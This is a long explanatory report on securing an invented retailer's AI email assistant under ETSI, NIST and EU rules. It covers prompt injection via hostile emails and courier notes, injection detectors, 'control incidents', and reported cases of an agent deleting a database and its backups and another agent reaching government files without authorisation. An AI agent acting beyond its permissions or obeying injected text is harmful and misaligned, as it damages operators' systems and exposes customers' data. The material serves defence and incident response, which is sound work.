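The retailer could also make the detector less sensitive. Suppose a lower setting catches 70% of hostile emails and wrongly flags only 0.1% of genuine ones. That gives 14 real alerts and about ten false ones. At £15 an hour, 95 fewer alerts save roughly £140 of staff time. The assistant receives five more hostile emails, and if 10% of those succeed at £50 each, the expected extra loss is £25. The lower setting is cheaper as long as the refund cap holds and the assistant can open only one customer's records. Without those limits, one of the five emails could expose the whole database,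 and the retailer would want the more sensitive setting.

Some events, such as a payment above the limit or a gap in the log, deserve an immediate response because they should never happen. The retailer can add another by creating a fake customer record that no genuine task needs and setting an alarm for whenever anything opens it. Security engineers call this a canary. It hardly ever raises a false alarm, so it can justify waking somebody at night.

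The original detector also misses one hostile email. If staff read a random sample of 500 of the 9,881 emails that raised no alert, they have about a 5% chance of finding it. To measure how often the detector misses hostile emails, they should send it some of their own.

### Slow changes

Provision 5.4.2-4 recommends monitoring performance over time to detect both sudden and gradual changes. Gradual changes are harder to detect. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems* describes a NIST study that lists detecting slow degradation among the main difficulties, along with logs scattered across systems and a lack of widely accepted standards for monitoring tools.

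Suppose the reading model normally classifies 20% of the 150 weekly refund requests as "damaged", which is 30 a week. One week it classifies 39 that way, or 26%. Chance alone would produce a figure at least that high in roughly one week in 20, so a single such week is weak evidence that anything has changed. If the share stays at 26% for four weeks, the total is 156 instead of 120, and chance is a very unlikely explanation.

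The count could have changed because of a badly packed batch of lamps, customers who have learned which word gets a refund, or a change in the model. To check whether the assistant is the cause, an engineer can send it the same 50 old emails every Monday. If those results change too, the cause is in the assistant.

### Why an update can reopen closed risks

In this invented case, the developer releases a new version of the reading model that follows instructions more closely. It may obey the retailer's system prompt better, but it may also be more likely to follow instructions in an email. The retailer's test results apply only to the old version. With ordinary software, an engineer can often see which lines have changed and concentrate on those, but retraining can change every weight in a model, and nobody can list which behaviours stayed the same.

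ETSI requires developers to provide security updates where possible and to notify operators, who have to pass the updates on to end-users (5.4.1-1). It only recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test its security again (5.4.1-2), and it doesn't define "major". The retailer could use a rule like this:

| Change | What to do before it goes live |
|---|---|
| Patch to a software library | Repeat the software checks |
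| Reworded system prompt | Repeat the hostile and genuine test emails |
| New model version or fine-tuning | Repeat all the release tests, with new attacks |
| New tool, data source or permission | Update the threat model, then repeat all the release tests |

A quick check of a new model version with 50 hostile emails will usually reveal that an update has broken something badly, but it can easily miss subtler problems. If the update has raised the attack success rate from 1% to 5%, there is about an 8% chance that all 50 attacks fail anyway (0.95^50). If the rate has doubled to 2%, the chance is 36%.

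Delaying an update is also risky, because the update may fix a weakness that attackers already know about. A library patch should go in within days. If a model update fixes a serious weakness, the retailer could switch before the full tests are finished and have a clerk approve every refund until then. ETSI recommends that developers help by offering preview access and numbered versions (5.4.1-3). It also requires operators to tell end-users before updating a model (5.2.3-4).

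An assessor can compare the model version in yesterday's log with the one in the latest test report. If they differ, either the retailer skipped the tests or the developer changed the model without the retailer noticing.

### Going back to a known good state

If an update goes wrong, the retailer needs to be able to restore a working version of the system. ETSI requires operators to adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks aimed at AI systems (5.2.1-3) and recommends ensuring they can restore a known good state (5.2.1-3.1). Developers and operators must also create, test and maintain an incident management plan and a recovery plan (5.2.2-5).

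A known good state for the assistant consists of the model version, system prompt, software, permissions, refund limits and list of approved connections that worked together. The retailer should save them together, with the test report showing that they worked. If it restores the old prompt but keeps a new model, it will be running a combination that nobody has tested.

Backups have to be stored where an AI agent can't access them. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that in May an AI agent at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses, deleted a live database and its backups after encountering mismatched credentials during a routine task. The chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without approval. Backups under a separate account that the agent couldn't access would have survived.

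Going back has limits that the recovery plan should cover:

- It doesn't undo what the assistant has already done. Staff still have to trace wrong refunds and correct misleading replies.
- It can bring back old weaknesses. If the good state dates from September, engineers have to reinstall every security patch since then.
- It doesn't help if the fault was there all along. A backdoor from the original training data is in every saved copy of that model.
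- The developer of a hosted model may have withdrawn the old version. The retailer then needs a second model that it has already tested, or enough staff to answer the emails.

Twice a year, the retailer can practise recovery by restoring the saved state on its test copy and running the release tests there. Untested backups often lack a password or a setting that somebody changed by hand.

### Retiring the system

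Eventually the developer stops supporting the model, or the retailer finds something better. ETSI requires developers to have contingency plans for when they can't provide updates (5.4.1-1.1), and the safest plan for an old model may be to stop using it.

When a developer or operator decommissions a model or system, provision 5.5.1-2 requires it to involve the data custodians and securely delete the applicable data and configuration details. The standard doesn't define "applicable". For the retailer, a sensible order is:

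1. Cancel the assistant's credentials and close its connections to the mailbox, database and refund software.
2. Use the inventory to find every copy of its data, including test copies, backups and anything the developer holds.
3. Set aside the records that the law or an open investigation requires, with a date for deleting them.
4. Delete the rest, and get written confirmation from the developer for its share.

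Credentials come first when a system is retired because a forgotten account is more dangerous than a forgotten file. Nobody watches a retired assistant's account, so a thief could use it for months. To confirm that the account is closed, an assessor can try to log in and check whether the developer is still sending bills.

If the retailer had fine-tuned a model on customers' emails, it would have to delete the model and its backups as well as the emails, because the model might still reproduce parts of them.

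When an organisation transfers or shares ownership of a model or its training data, Provision 5.5.1-1 requires it to involve data custodians and "securely dispose of these assets". Taken literally, this would require a company that shares ownership of a model to destroy something it still partly owns. ETSI probably means that a seller should delete the copies it no longer has a right to. The provision's stated purpose is to prevent security problems from passing from one system to the next, so a replacement assistant should also start with new credentials, and any old data it receives should be reviewed again.

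### The ten key practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages for incidents involving AI agents. The last column of the table applies them to the retailer.

| Stage | Practice | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Give the assistant access to one customer's records at a time |
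| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and personnel readiness | Run the stop drill with the clerk on duty |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Set an alarm on the fake customer's record |
| Detect | 4. Validate and secure monitors | Send hostile test emails to the detector |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Copy logs and settings before anyone edits them |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Cancel tokens, block connections and hold refunds |
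| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Repeat the live checks before restarting |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Tell everyone whose details leaked |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Tell the regulator where the law requires it |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Publish an account that other companies can learn from |

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, rather than for companies like the retailer, but they add that the practices may also apply to those who deploy such agents. Some of the advice makes sense only for a developer. One example in The National Law Review's summary is "training-safe recovery", which means correcting a model after an incident during training without reinforcing the bad behaviour or making it harder to detect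 next time.

The agencies' main new idea is the "control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits its operator set. The AI system is the source of the incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target. The two can overlap, for example when an agent breaks into another company's computers, but a control incident can also happen without a break-in, as when an agent makes an unauthorized payment. A near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

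Under this definition, an action counts as instructed if an attacker caused it through prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor. The distinction is useful after an incident, when the company has to either shut out an attacker or find out why its own system departed from its task. But the definition excludes the retailer's most likely incident, a refund paid because of a hostile email. The retailer therefore also needs an ordinary incident plan, and it has to start responding before it has classified the event, since the cause is often discovered last.

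The agencies leave severity scores for incidents to future work, so an organisation has to set its own. The National Law Review expects the practices to become the benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed AI reasonably. It also calls the document the first government effort of its kind for AI agents, but the joint guidance of May came earlier.

### A leak at the retailer

On 19 January a customer, Mr Evans, phones to report that the assistant's reply about his late parcel included the name, address and front-door code of a Mrs Price. The courier's driver had left the parcel with her and typed these details into a delivery note. The model that writes the replies has been receiving these notes since December, when a manager connected the assistant to the courier.

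The clerk stops the assistant. An engineer then copies the logs, the note, the prompt and the settings, so that the evidence survives if someone corrects the prompt. Nobody knows yet whether the driver was careless or somebody planted the text.

NIST held a workshop on such problems in May, with more than 400 participants, and published the workshop report in November. ExecutiveGov reports three gaps that are relevant to what the retailer does next.

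The first is in monitoring, where conventional tools track networks, devices and logins and may not detect prompt injection, a change in a model's behaviour or an unauthorised action by an agent. Mr Evans noticed the problem, but the retailer's tools detected nothing wrong on 19 January because the assistant used its own account to email the right customer.

The second was containment. An agent can reach several tools and services, so isolating one machine may not stop it, and participants wanted to be able to contain an agent by withdrawing its permissions. The retailer prepared for this when it wrote its stop procedure. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, also warns that organisations that can't tell how far an incident reaches may suspend far more than they need to. The retailer's logs help it avoid stopping too much for too long. They show that 85 replies since December drew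 on a courier's note, and staff find other people's details in four of them. Without the logs, staff would have to suspect every reply since the launch.

The third gap is in forensics. A model can give different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators may not be able to reproduce an incident. If the model copies a neighbour's details from this note one time in ten, a single replay will look normal 90% of the time. The engineer would need 22 replays for a 90% chance of seeing the fault again. Testing a repair takes even longer, because a fault that still occurred one time in ten would go unseen in 28 replays about 5% of the time.

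The workshop's findings are its participants' views, and the report doesn't measure how often any of these gaps has made an incident worse. Participants also pointed out that suppliers often hold the records investigators need, so the retailer has to address this in its contracts. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response, with one part on attacks against AI systems and possibly another on misuse and malfunction. NIST has set no deadlines.

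### Mrs Price and other outsiders

Mrs Price has no account with the retailer and has never used its assistant. She needs to change her door code today, and she won't know that unless somebody tells her.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the October practices leave out outsiders affected by an incident. He co-founded Mitiga, a security company, so he has a commercial interest in persuading potential victims that they need more protection. Practice 8, however, is about outsiders. According to The National Law Review, it includes notifying anyone whose systems an agent compromised and sharing timelines and transcripts with their investigators. The agencies also recommend a channel for outsiders to report problems.

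His criticism is stronger if it's about what outsiders can do for themselves. All of this advice is voluntary and addressed to the organisation that runs the agent. Outsiders can also learn about an incident late. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government portal on 18 June, and that Services Australia, the agency concerned, didn't hear about it until 10 September. Organisations that could be affected by someone else's agent therefore have to monitor their own systems.

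ETSI recommends that developers and operators support end-users and affected entities during and after an incident (5.3.1-3). It also recommends setting out the process in contracts with end-users, but those contracts don't help Mrs Price. The retailer's incident plan should name someone to contact people like her and set a deadline for doing so.

US organisations can also report incidents to CISA, though most are not required to. Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026) reports that the form takes about 30 minutes to complete. The form's questions about the cause cover malicious software, hacking, deception and insiders, none of which obviously fits an assistant that repeated a driver's note.

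### Changing the threat model and the design

The quickest fix is to add a line to the system prompt telling the model not to mention neighbours. That might work most of the time, but checking it would take all those replays. A better fix is to stop sending the notes to the model. Ordinary software can turn each note into a preset status, such as "left with neighbour" or "returned to depot", and an engineer can confirm the change by looking at the list of fields the model receives.

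The threat table then needs a new row, with couriers' notes as the entry point and the lead engineer as the owner. The row should cover both hostile instructions and door codes, since a note could have contained either just as easily. Staff should also look for the same weakness elsewhere. For example, customers can type delivery instructions when they order, and the next leak could come from that text if it reaches the second model.

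The ranking may also have to change, but one incident is weak evidence of how common a problem is. The four bad replies out of 85 are better evidence, since they suggest that roughly one note in 20 caused a leak while the connection was open. The finance director's record of accepted risks lists changes of limit, model or developer as reasons for a review. She should add new connections to that list and sign the record again.

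Investigators should also ask why the network let the manager connect the courier without a security review. Perhaps a clerk had also noticed a driver's phone number in a draft before Christmas, deleted it and told nobody. If so, that near miss was a warning before any harm was done. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* suggests recording the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how people contained the incident and its effects. A clerk could record this on half a page.

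Finally, the 85 notes go into the release tests, and the assistant returns to the first step of its rollout, where it proposes replies and staff send them. An assessor who visits in March can compare the incident report with the threat table, the list of fields and the test set, and check that all three changed after 19 January.

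## Dividing duties between developer and operator

The developer of the retailer's model had no part in the leak of Mrs Price's door code. It didn't know about the connection to the courier, and it won't hear about the leak unless the retailer reports it. But other companies may be feeding delivery notes to the same model, and the developer could warn all of them at once.

### What each side knows and has to pass on

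The developer has the test results and knows what changed between versions, while the retailer deploying the model knows what it is connected to and the consequences of a wrong answer.

The developer can also compare reports from different customers. Suppose 40 shops use the model and each notices one odd refund in a month. Each shop would reasonably blame a careless clerk or a lying customer. If all 40 sent in the email behind the refund, the developer might find the same hidden sentence in every one.

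ETSI's standard covers only one direction of this exchange in any detail:

| Who tells whom | What | Provision | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tells operator | Threats it can't resolve | Required (5.1.3-2) | "Instructions hidden in emails sometimes work." |
| Developer tells operator | Intended scope, limits and ways of failing | Developer has to document the design; sharing the documents is recommended (5.2.4-1) | "We have not tested the model in Welsh." |
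| Developer tells operator | Test findings | Recommended (5.2.5-3) | "Ten in every 100 hostile emails succeeded." |
| Developer tells operator | Safe settings and help with integration | Required (5.3.1-2) | "Turn off image reading if you don't need it." |
| Developer tells operator | What happens to users' data | Required (5.3.1-1) | "We keep emails for 30 days and don't train on them." |
| Developer tells operator | Changes | Required for security updates (5.4.1-1); previews and numbered versions recommended (5.4.1-3) | "The new version replaces this one on 1 March. You can try it now." |
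| Operator tells developer | Incidents | None | "Your model copied a neighbour's door code into a reply." |
| Operator tells developer | Misuse | None | "Somebody sent us 400 versions of the same hostile email." |
| Operator tells developer | Assumptions that proved wrong | None | "You assumed a person approves every payment. Ours pays small refunds itself." |

The retailer needs some of this information to meet its own duties. Under 5.3.1-1, it has to tell customers where and how it uses and stores their data, including whether anyone uses that data for retraining. It can't write that notice until the developer tells it what happens to the emails.

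Provision 5.3.1-2 requires an outside developer to supply "all necessary information" for the operator's guidance to users, but it does not define "necessary". The retailer can test what it receives by asking an engineer new to the model to set up a test copy using only the developer's guidance. Any question the engineer has to ask shows a gap in the guidance, which the retailer can raise with the developer.

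The standard neither requires nor recommends that operators report back to developers. NCSC and CISA come closer, since they want organisations to keep lines of communication open for security feedback, both internally and externally. The retailer can help by sending the developer the hostile text, the model version, the number of attempts and the result, with customers' names removed.

### Open models and fine-tuned models

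The volunteer who modified the retailer's Welsh translation model is a developer under ETSI's definition, which covers individuals and open-source models. But the retailer may know the volunteer only by a username, and the volunteer has no obligation to reply to it.

The retailer then takes over the developer's rows in the table. It has to test the model, record the limits it finds and check for new versions. It could pay a software company to do this and to repair the code around the model, but that company would know no more than the retailer about the training data. Where a row stays blank, it is safest to assume a bad answer. For example, if nobody knows how often hostile text fools the translator, the retailer should plan as if it often does.

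An operator that fine-tunes a model also takes on the developer's duties, because ETSI counts anyone who adapts a model or system as a developer. If the retailer trained its model further on 5,000 old emails, the original developer's test findings would no longer be reliable, since the training might have weakened the model's resistance to attacks.

The retailer can work out who needs to fix a fault by running the same attacks on the original model and the fine-tuned one. If 300 hostile emails fool the original model four times and the fine-tuned one 30 times, the retailer's training probably caused most of the problem. If they fool both about 30 times, the retailer needs to report the fault to the developer.

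Smaller changes are harder to classify. Writing a system prompt or connecting the refund software arguably adapts the system, even though the weights stay the same, so many operators are probably developers too. Recording who made each change and making that party responsible for testing it is more useful than arguing over who counts as a developer.

### A hosted model that changes without notice

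Each week, the retailer runs the same 50 old emails through the system as a check. One Monday, nine of the results are different, although nobody at the retailer has changed anything. The developer may have replaced the model, or it may have changed a filter in front of the model without updating the version number.

The retailer should have a clerk approve every refund until it knows which. The retailer may have no grounds for complaint, because ETSI only recommends that developers help operators evaluate changes.

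The developer may have had a good reason. If an attack is spreading, 30 days' notice would leave every customer exposed for 30 days, and a detailed announcement could help the attackers. A fair contract therefore treats planned changes and urgent fixes differently. It should also cover filters and default settings, because changing either can alter the results as much as a new model can.

### A chain of four firms

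Suppose instead that a developer trains the model, a cloud company hosts it, a software company builds an email assistant on it, and the retailer runs the assistant. On 1 June the developer discovers that a new kind of hidden instruction works.

If each firm takes five working days to read the warning, assess it and pass it on, it reaches the retailer after three weeks, though nobody was especially slow. And if each handover has a 90% chance of happening at all, the chance that the warning arrives is:

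0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%

The warning may also lose detail before it reaches the retailer. For example, "This works one time in ten when the email has an attachment" could become "Please remain alert to prompt injection."

ETSI's definitions don't settle how the software company and the retailer should divide their duties. An operator can be a business that deploys AI for other organisations under contract, so both are operators, and each may assume the other is warning the customers. For cloud companies, provision 5.2.2-6 recommends contracts that support compliance with the standard's infrastructure requirements.

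The retailer can shorten the chain of communication by subscribing directly to the developer's security notices. It can also ask the software company to get its suppliers to make the same promises that it makes to the retailer. A one-page list should name one firm for each task, such as installing patches, stopping the service and telling customers. The retailer also needs a way to report faults directly to the developer, because the software company might prefer that its other customers didn't hear about them.

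These arrangements often fail because the notices go to whoever opened the account, and that person has left. An assessor can ask to see each supplier's latest notice, and ask who read it and what they did about it.

### Contract terms the retailer needs

The table outlines the terms to ask for. The periods are invented, and a lawyer would have to draft the clauses.

| Term | What the retailer asks for | What it might accept |
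|---|---|---|
| Versions | Numbers that cover the model, filters and default settings; each version stays available for six months after its replacement arrives | Three months |
| Notice | 30 days for planned changes; the same day for urgent fixes | A public page of changes that the retailer checks |
| Logs | A record of each request, the version used and any filter that acted, kept for a year | 30 days, if the retailer can copy the records |
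| Incidents | A warning within 24 hours if somebody may have seen its customers' emails; preserved evidence and a named contact | 72 hours |
| Testing | Permission for the retailer and an independent tester to attack its assistant; the developer's own findings | Agreed dates and no attacks on shared servers |
| Exit | 90 days to move; return of its data; written confirmation of deletion | 30 days, if the retailer already has a tested replacement |

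NCSC and CISA want providers to supply high-quality audit logs at no extra charge, which supports the retailer's position on logs. The retailer should make promises too, such as reporting successful attacks within five working days and telling the developer before using the model for something new.

A shop that spends a few hundred pounds a month can't rewrite a large developer's standard terms. But it can compare several developers' terms before choosing, or buy from a smaller software company that is willing to negotiate. It can also make up for some missing terms by running its 50 test emails daily instead of weekly if the developer doesn't give notice of changes, and by keeping more of its own logs if the developer doesn't share any.

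The retailer has no such replacement for incident notification, because it can't see the developer's servers. If it can win only one concession, notification is probably the one to ask for. Participants in the NIST workshop also wanted these contracts to include audit rights and commitments on evidence.

Provision 5.1.3-3 recommends that operators get assurance that outside parties responsible for a risk can address it, because a promise is of little use if the supplier can't keep it. For the notice clause, the retailer could ask for the developer's last three change notices and check how much warning each one gave.

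### Reporting flaws that may have no patch

A vulnerability disclosure policy sets out how outsiders can report a weakness, what testing they may do and when to expect an answer. ETSI's provision 5.2.2-4 requires both developers and operators to publish one, so the retailer needs its own even though it didn't train the model. NCSC and CISA add that organisations should consent to security researchers finding and reporting vulnerabilities. Without that consent, a researcher who finds a way to get refunds may not report it, because testing another company's system without permission is a crime in many countries.

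Under the policy, reports about models should also include the exact text, the time and the number of attempts, because a model may follow a malicious instruction once and ignore it the next 19 times. The policy should also explain that a reply containing another customer's address counts as a vulnerability, while a rude reply is a matter for customer service.

After that, the retailer has to find out where the fault lies. If the refund software ignores the daily limit when two requests arrive together, an engineer can rewrite the faulty code, test it and close the report. If the model follows a particular instruction that it shouldn't, the developer can train it not to, but a different wording may still work, and the extra training may make the model worse at something else. Retraining also doesn't change copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

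ETSI allows for this by requiring patches only "where possible". A developer that can't remove a flaw can still reduce it, measure what remains and advise operators. An entry might read, "This attack worked in 15% of our tests and now works in 2%. Don't let the model make payments without a limit it can't change."

The lack of a patch also complicates publication, because researchers commonly wait for a fix before they publish, and here one may never come. Publishing the exact sentence would help fraudsters, but keeping everything secret would leave operators unprotected. A reasonable compromise is for the developer to tell operators immediately what the attack can do and how to limit it, and to agree with the researcher on a date for publishing the rest.

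### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act uses the terms provider and deployer, which correspond roughly to developer and operator. Most of its security duties concern high-risk systems. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), high-risk systems include those for recruitment and assessing creditworthiness, which Annex III lists, and AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, which Annex I covers. The retailer's email assistant is unlikely to be high-risk, but a tool that sorted its job applications would be.

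Article 15 covers the design of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 15* summarises it as requiring appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, including measures against data poisoning, model poisoning and breaches of confidentiality. The article doesn't name prompt injection, but it covers inputs designed to make a model err, which probably include hostile emails.

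Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months and tell the provider about serious incidents. For high-risk systems, this reporting duty fills the gap in ETSI's standard. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes that Article 26's training requirements remain, although the EU has relaxed the Act's general duty on AI literacy.

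Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. It can also become a provider by putting an ordinary system to a high-risk use. The retailer could become a provider by rebranding a recruitment tool without changing it, but this wouldn't make it a developer in ETSI's sense.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote part of Article 25 in July. When a new provider takes over, the original one must supply technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. Suppliers of models and other components must also agree in writing on what information and help they will give the provider of a high-risk system. The regulation adds fines for breaching either duty.

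Both duties have awkward limits. The original provider doesn't have to make the handover if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so a sentence in its terms may be enough. The written agreement isn't required for free and open-source components unless they are general-purpose AI models. A company that builds a recruitment tool on an open language model therefore seems to need an agreement with whoever released the model, and that party may be impossible to contact.

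The regulation also moved the high-risk dates, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has its own timetable:

| Rules | Date from which they apply |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI, and marking generated content | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for marking by systems already on the market) |
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting duties | 11 September 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 15, 25 and 26: Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 |
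| Cyber Resilience Act: most other duties | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 15, 25 and 26: Annex I products | 2 August 2028 |

Legal 500 points out that the high-risk dates are fixed regardless of when the supporting standards appear, so companies shouldn't plan on another extension. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that following those standards will create a presumption that a provider meets the corresponding duties. EN 304 223 doesn't claim to create this presumption and lists the AI Act only as an informative reference.

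A high-risk system in use before the Act's rules apply to it generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This avoids penalising companies for past designs, but it could tempt some to postpone a redesign that would improve security. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The first row of the table could affect the retailer if it sold to customers in Ireland. Data Protection Report says that a company with its own branded chatbot has to tell people they are talking to AI and mark generated content in a machine-readable form. Most companies will need their model's supplier to provide the marking, so the retailer should require this in the contract.

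The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements, including companies that sell software, to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of discovery and a fuller notification within 72 hours, so they can't wait until they have a patch. A shop that only uses the software isn't its manufacturer, so it doesn't have these reporting duties. Better Regulation's *Article 71 Entry into force and application* (2024) gives the Act's starting dates.

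A new paragraph of the AI Act, Article 42(3), covers high-risk systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act. If such a system meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions, the law treats it as complying with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The provider still has to meet the accuracy and robustness requirements separately.

In the UK and the US, the main documents on AI security remain voluntary. They include the 2023 guidelines, the UK's code of practice, the joint guidance of May 2026 and the October practices on agent incidents. ExecutiveGov reports that Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill in September to create a five-member federal board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging AI risks, but the board would have no regulatory role. Other laws still bind companies in both countries. For example, UK data protection law applies to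 the retailer's leak of Mrs Price's details.

### Who should bear more of the burden

NCSC and CISA want providers of AI components to take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain, because those users typically lack the visibility or expertise to assess the risks. This arrangement is also cheaper. If 2,000 shops use a model and the developer can halve the success rate of attacks for £100,000, the improvement costs £50 per shop. No shop could buy the same protection for £50, and none of them can retrain a hosted model.

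The argument for placing duties on operators is that they choose how the system is used and benefit from it. The same weakness is much more dangerous in an assistant that can open every customer's record than in one that only sends tracking links. A developer that had to pay for all the harm might charge every operator enough to cover the riskiest uses, or forbid operators from letting the assistant issue refunds. A retailer that could make the developer pay for bad refunds would have less reason to keep its £50 refund limit.

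Both arguments depend on assumptions that often fail. A developer can fix a flaw once for everyone only if a fix exists, and prompt injection has no complete fix. Much of the remaining protection comes from permissions and limits, which the operator sets. But an operator can't sensibly choose how to use a model unless someone has told it how often the model fails.

It therefore makes sense to hold operators responsible for what they let the model do, and to require developers to share what they have found out about it. Once a developer has run its tests, it can pass on the results with little effort, while a customer would struggle to reproduce them. Developers may object that the results could help attackers or mislead buyers. They can reduce both problems by sharing the results in confidence and describing how they ran the tests. On this view, ETSI should require developers to share test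 results instead of only recommending it.

An attack may still succeed when both the developer and the retailer have done their part. Their contract may settle which of them pays, but the retailer's customers haven't signed it. NCSC and CISA define a provider broadly enough to include any organisation that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name. The retailer is therefore a provider to its own customers, and if it expects the developer to take responsibility for users further down the chain, its customers can expect the same of the retailer.

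## Whether existing guidelines are practical enough

The retailer's tests, limits and contracts depend on somebody there knowing what to ask for. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations and found most unprepared to secure their machine learning systems. Governments, standards bodies and companies have since published a great deal of advice. A large developer can pay specialists to interpret it, but the retailer needs advice that its own staff can use.

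### What organisations do now

The World Economic Forum's 2026 survey found that 64% of organisations assess the security of their AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier. The 64% is made up of 40% that review their tools periodically and 24% that assess them only once. Roughly a third of organisations have no process for checking a tool before they deploy it.

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology carried out the fieldwork for its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) between August and December 2025. According to an official summary of the survey, 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, but only 24% of those, or about 7% of all businesses, had security measures to manage the risks.

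The difference probably comes mostly from who answered. AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences* reports that the World Economic Forum questioned 804 executives, academics, and civil society and public-sector cybersecurity leaders in 92 countries. The UK survey includes businesses with only a few employees, and businesses that are only considering AI and may have nothing to protect yet. If 40 of every 100 businesses were only considering AI and had no measures, then 24 of the 60 that use it would have some, or 40%. For a company like the retailer, the UK survey is still the better guide.

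Neither survey shows whether the checks are any good, or whether published guidelines caused the improvement.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of 161 papers that covers responsible AI in general and not only security, reports that companies increasingly adopt guidelines, toolkits and documentation. It suggests that the main difficulty may now be that these are not tailored well enough to particular products, industries and ways of working.

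### Four tests of a practical guideline

A practical guideline should:

1. name who acts;
2. describe what they have to do;
3. specify what evidence shows that they did it;
4. set how much is enough.

ETSI's provision on hashes (5.2.4-1.2) comes close to passing all four tests. Developers have to publish the hashes, the published hashes are the evidence that they complied, and one hash per component is enough. The main omission is that the provision doesn't require anyone to compare the hash with the file.

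Provision 5.1.2-2, which requires AI systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure", is much less practical, although it covers a more important part of the work. ETSI doesn't divide this work between developers and operators. The provision requires a result without specifying the steps an engineer should take to achieve it. It also doesn't specify what evidence is needed or how many attacks may succeed. The retailer's release test allowed three undue refunds from 300 hostile emails. A competitor could allow 30, or test with only ten emails, and claim conformity just as easily.

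The standard has 72 provisions, counting sub-provisions, and 49 of them contain at least one requirement ("shall"). None of the 72 sets a number, such as a maximum attack success rate or a deadline for installing a patch.

ETSI's drafters probably weren't careless, because resistance to attack is harder to verify than the existence of a hash. The result depends heavily on how testers measure it. GPT-5.5 withstood all 949 attacks in one set of tests, but attacks succeeded about a fifth of the time in another.

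### What ETSI's implementation guide adds

ETSI publishes a 74-page guide, TR 104 128, alongside the 16-page standard. For each provision, the guide describes the threats, gives example measures and lists further reading. The examples cover four cases: a chatbot built on another company's model, a fraud detector, a company selling access to its own language model, and a small organisation developing an open one.

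The guide gives steps for meeting provision 5.1.2-2. The team threat-models the design, chooses standard controls, links each control to a test case, and plans for monitoring, incidents and recovery. A chatbot team takes its threats from OWASP's list for language models. A fraud-detection team uses OWASP's AI Exchange and looks for attacks such as poisoning and evasion. A company selling access to its model uses MITRE ATLAS with ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional attacks, and includes its public API in the threat model. The small organisation can do lighter threat modelling.

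| Test | Provision 5.1.2-2 | With the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Developers and operators, with no division of work | Examples for four kinds of project, but still no division of work |
| What to do | Make the system "withstand" attacks and failures | Threat-model it, choose controls, and plan for incidents and recovery |
| What evidence | None specified | A record of each control and the test cases for it |
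| How much is enough | No limit | No limit |

The link between controls and test cases is the most useful addition, because an assessor can choose any control and ask to see its test. But the guide sets no pass mark for the tests, so the retailer could test a filter, find that it misses 40 of 100 hostile emails, and still have the record the guide calls for.

The guide's advice that chatbot teams use input validation to "prevent" prompt injection could also mislead, because no filter reliably prevents it. A retailer that read only this page might install a filter and leave its refund software without a limit. The guide's advice on permissions, which appears under another provision, would help the retailer avoid that mistake.

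The four scenarios also vary in usefulness. In one chatbot example, a small shop's assistant recommends products and tracks orders. This is close to the retailer's situation, except that the shop's assistant doesn't pay refunds. The guide gives a detailed example of role-specific staff training for the chatbot, then recommends a "similar approach" for the other three projects.

The guide is also slightly out of date. ETSI wrote it for the technical specification of April 2025, which required organisations to update their AI security training "where necessary". The European Standard drops that qualifier, so someone working only from the guide will see a weaker requirement than the standard's.

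### The other main documents

NIST has three documents at different stages of completion. SP 800-218A, finished in 2024, adds AI practices to NIST's general framework for developing secure software. It is for developers of AI models and systems and for organisations that buy them. It doesn't cover deployment or operation, so the retailer would find it more useful for questioning a supplier than for running its own assistant.

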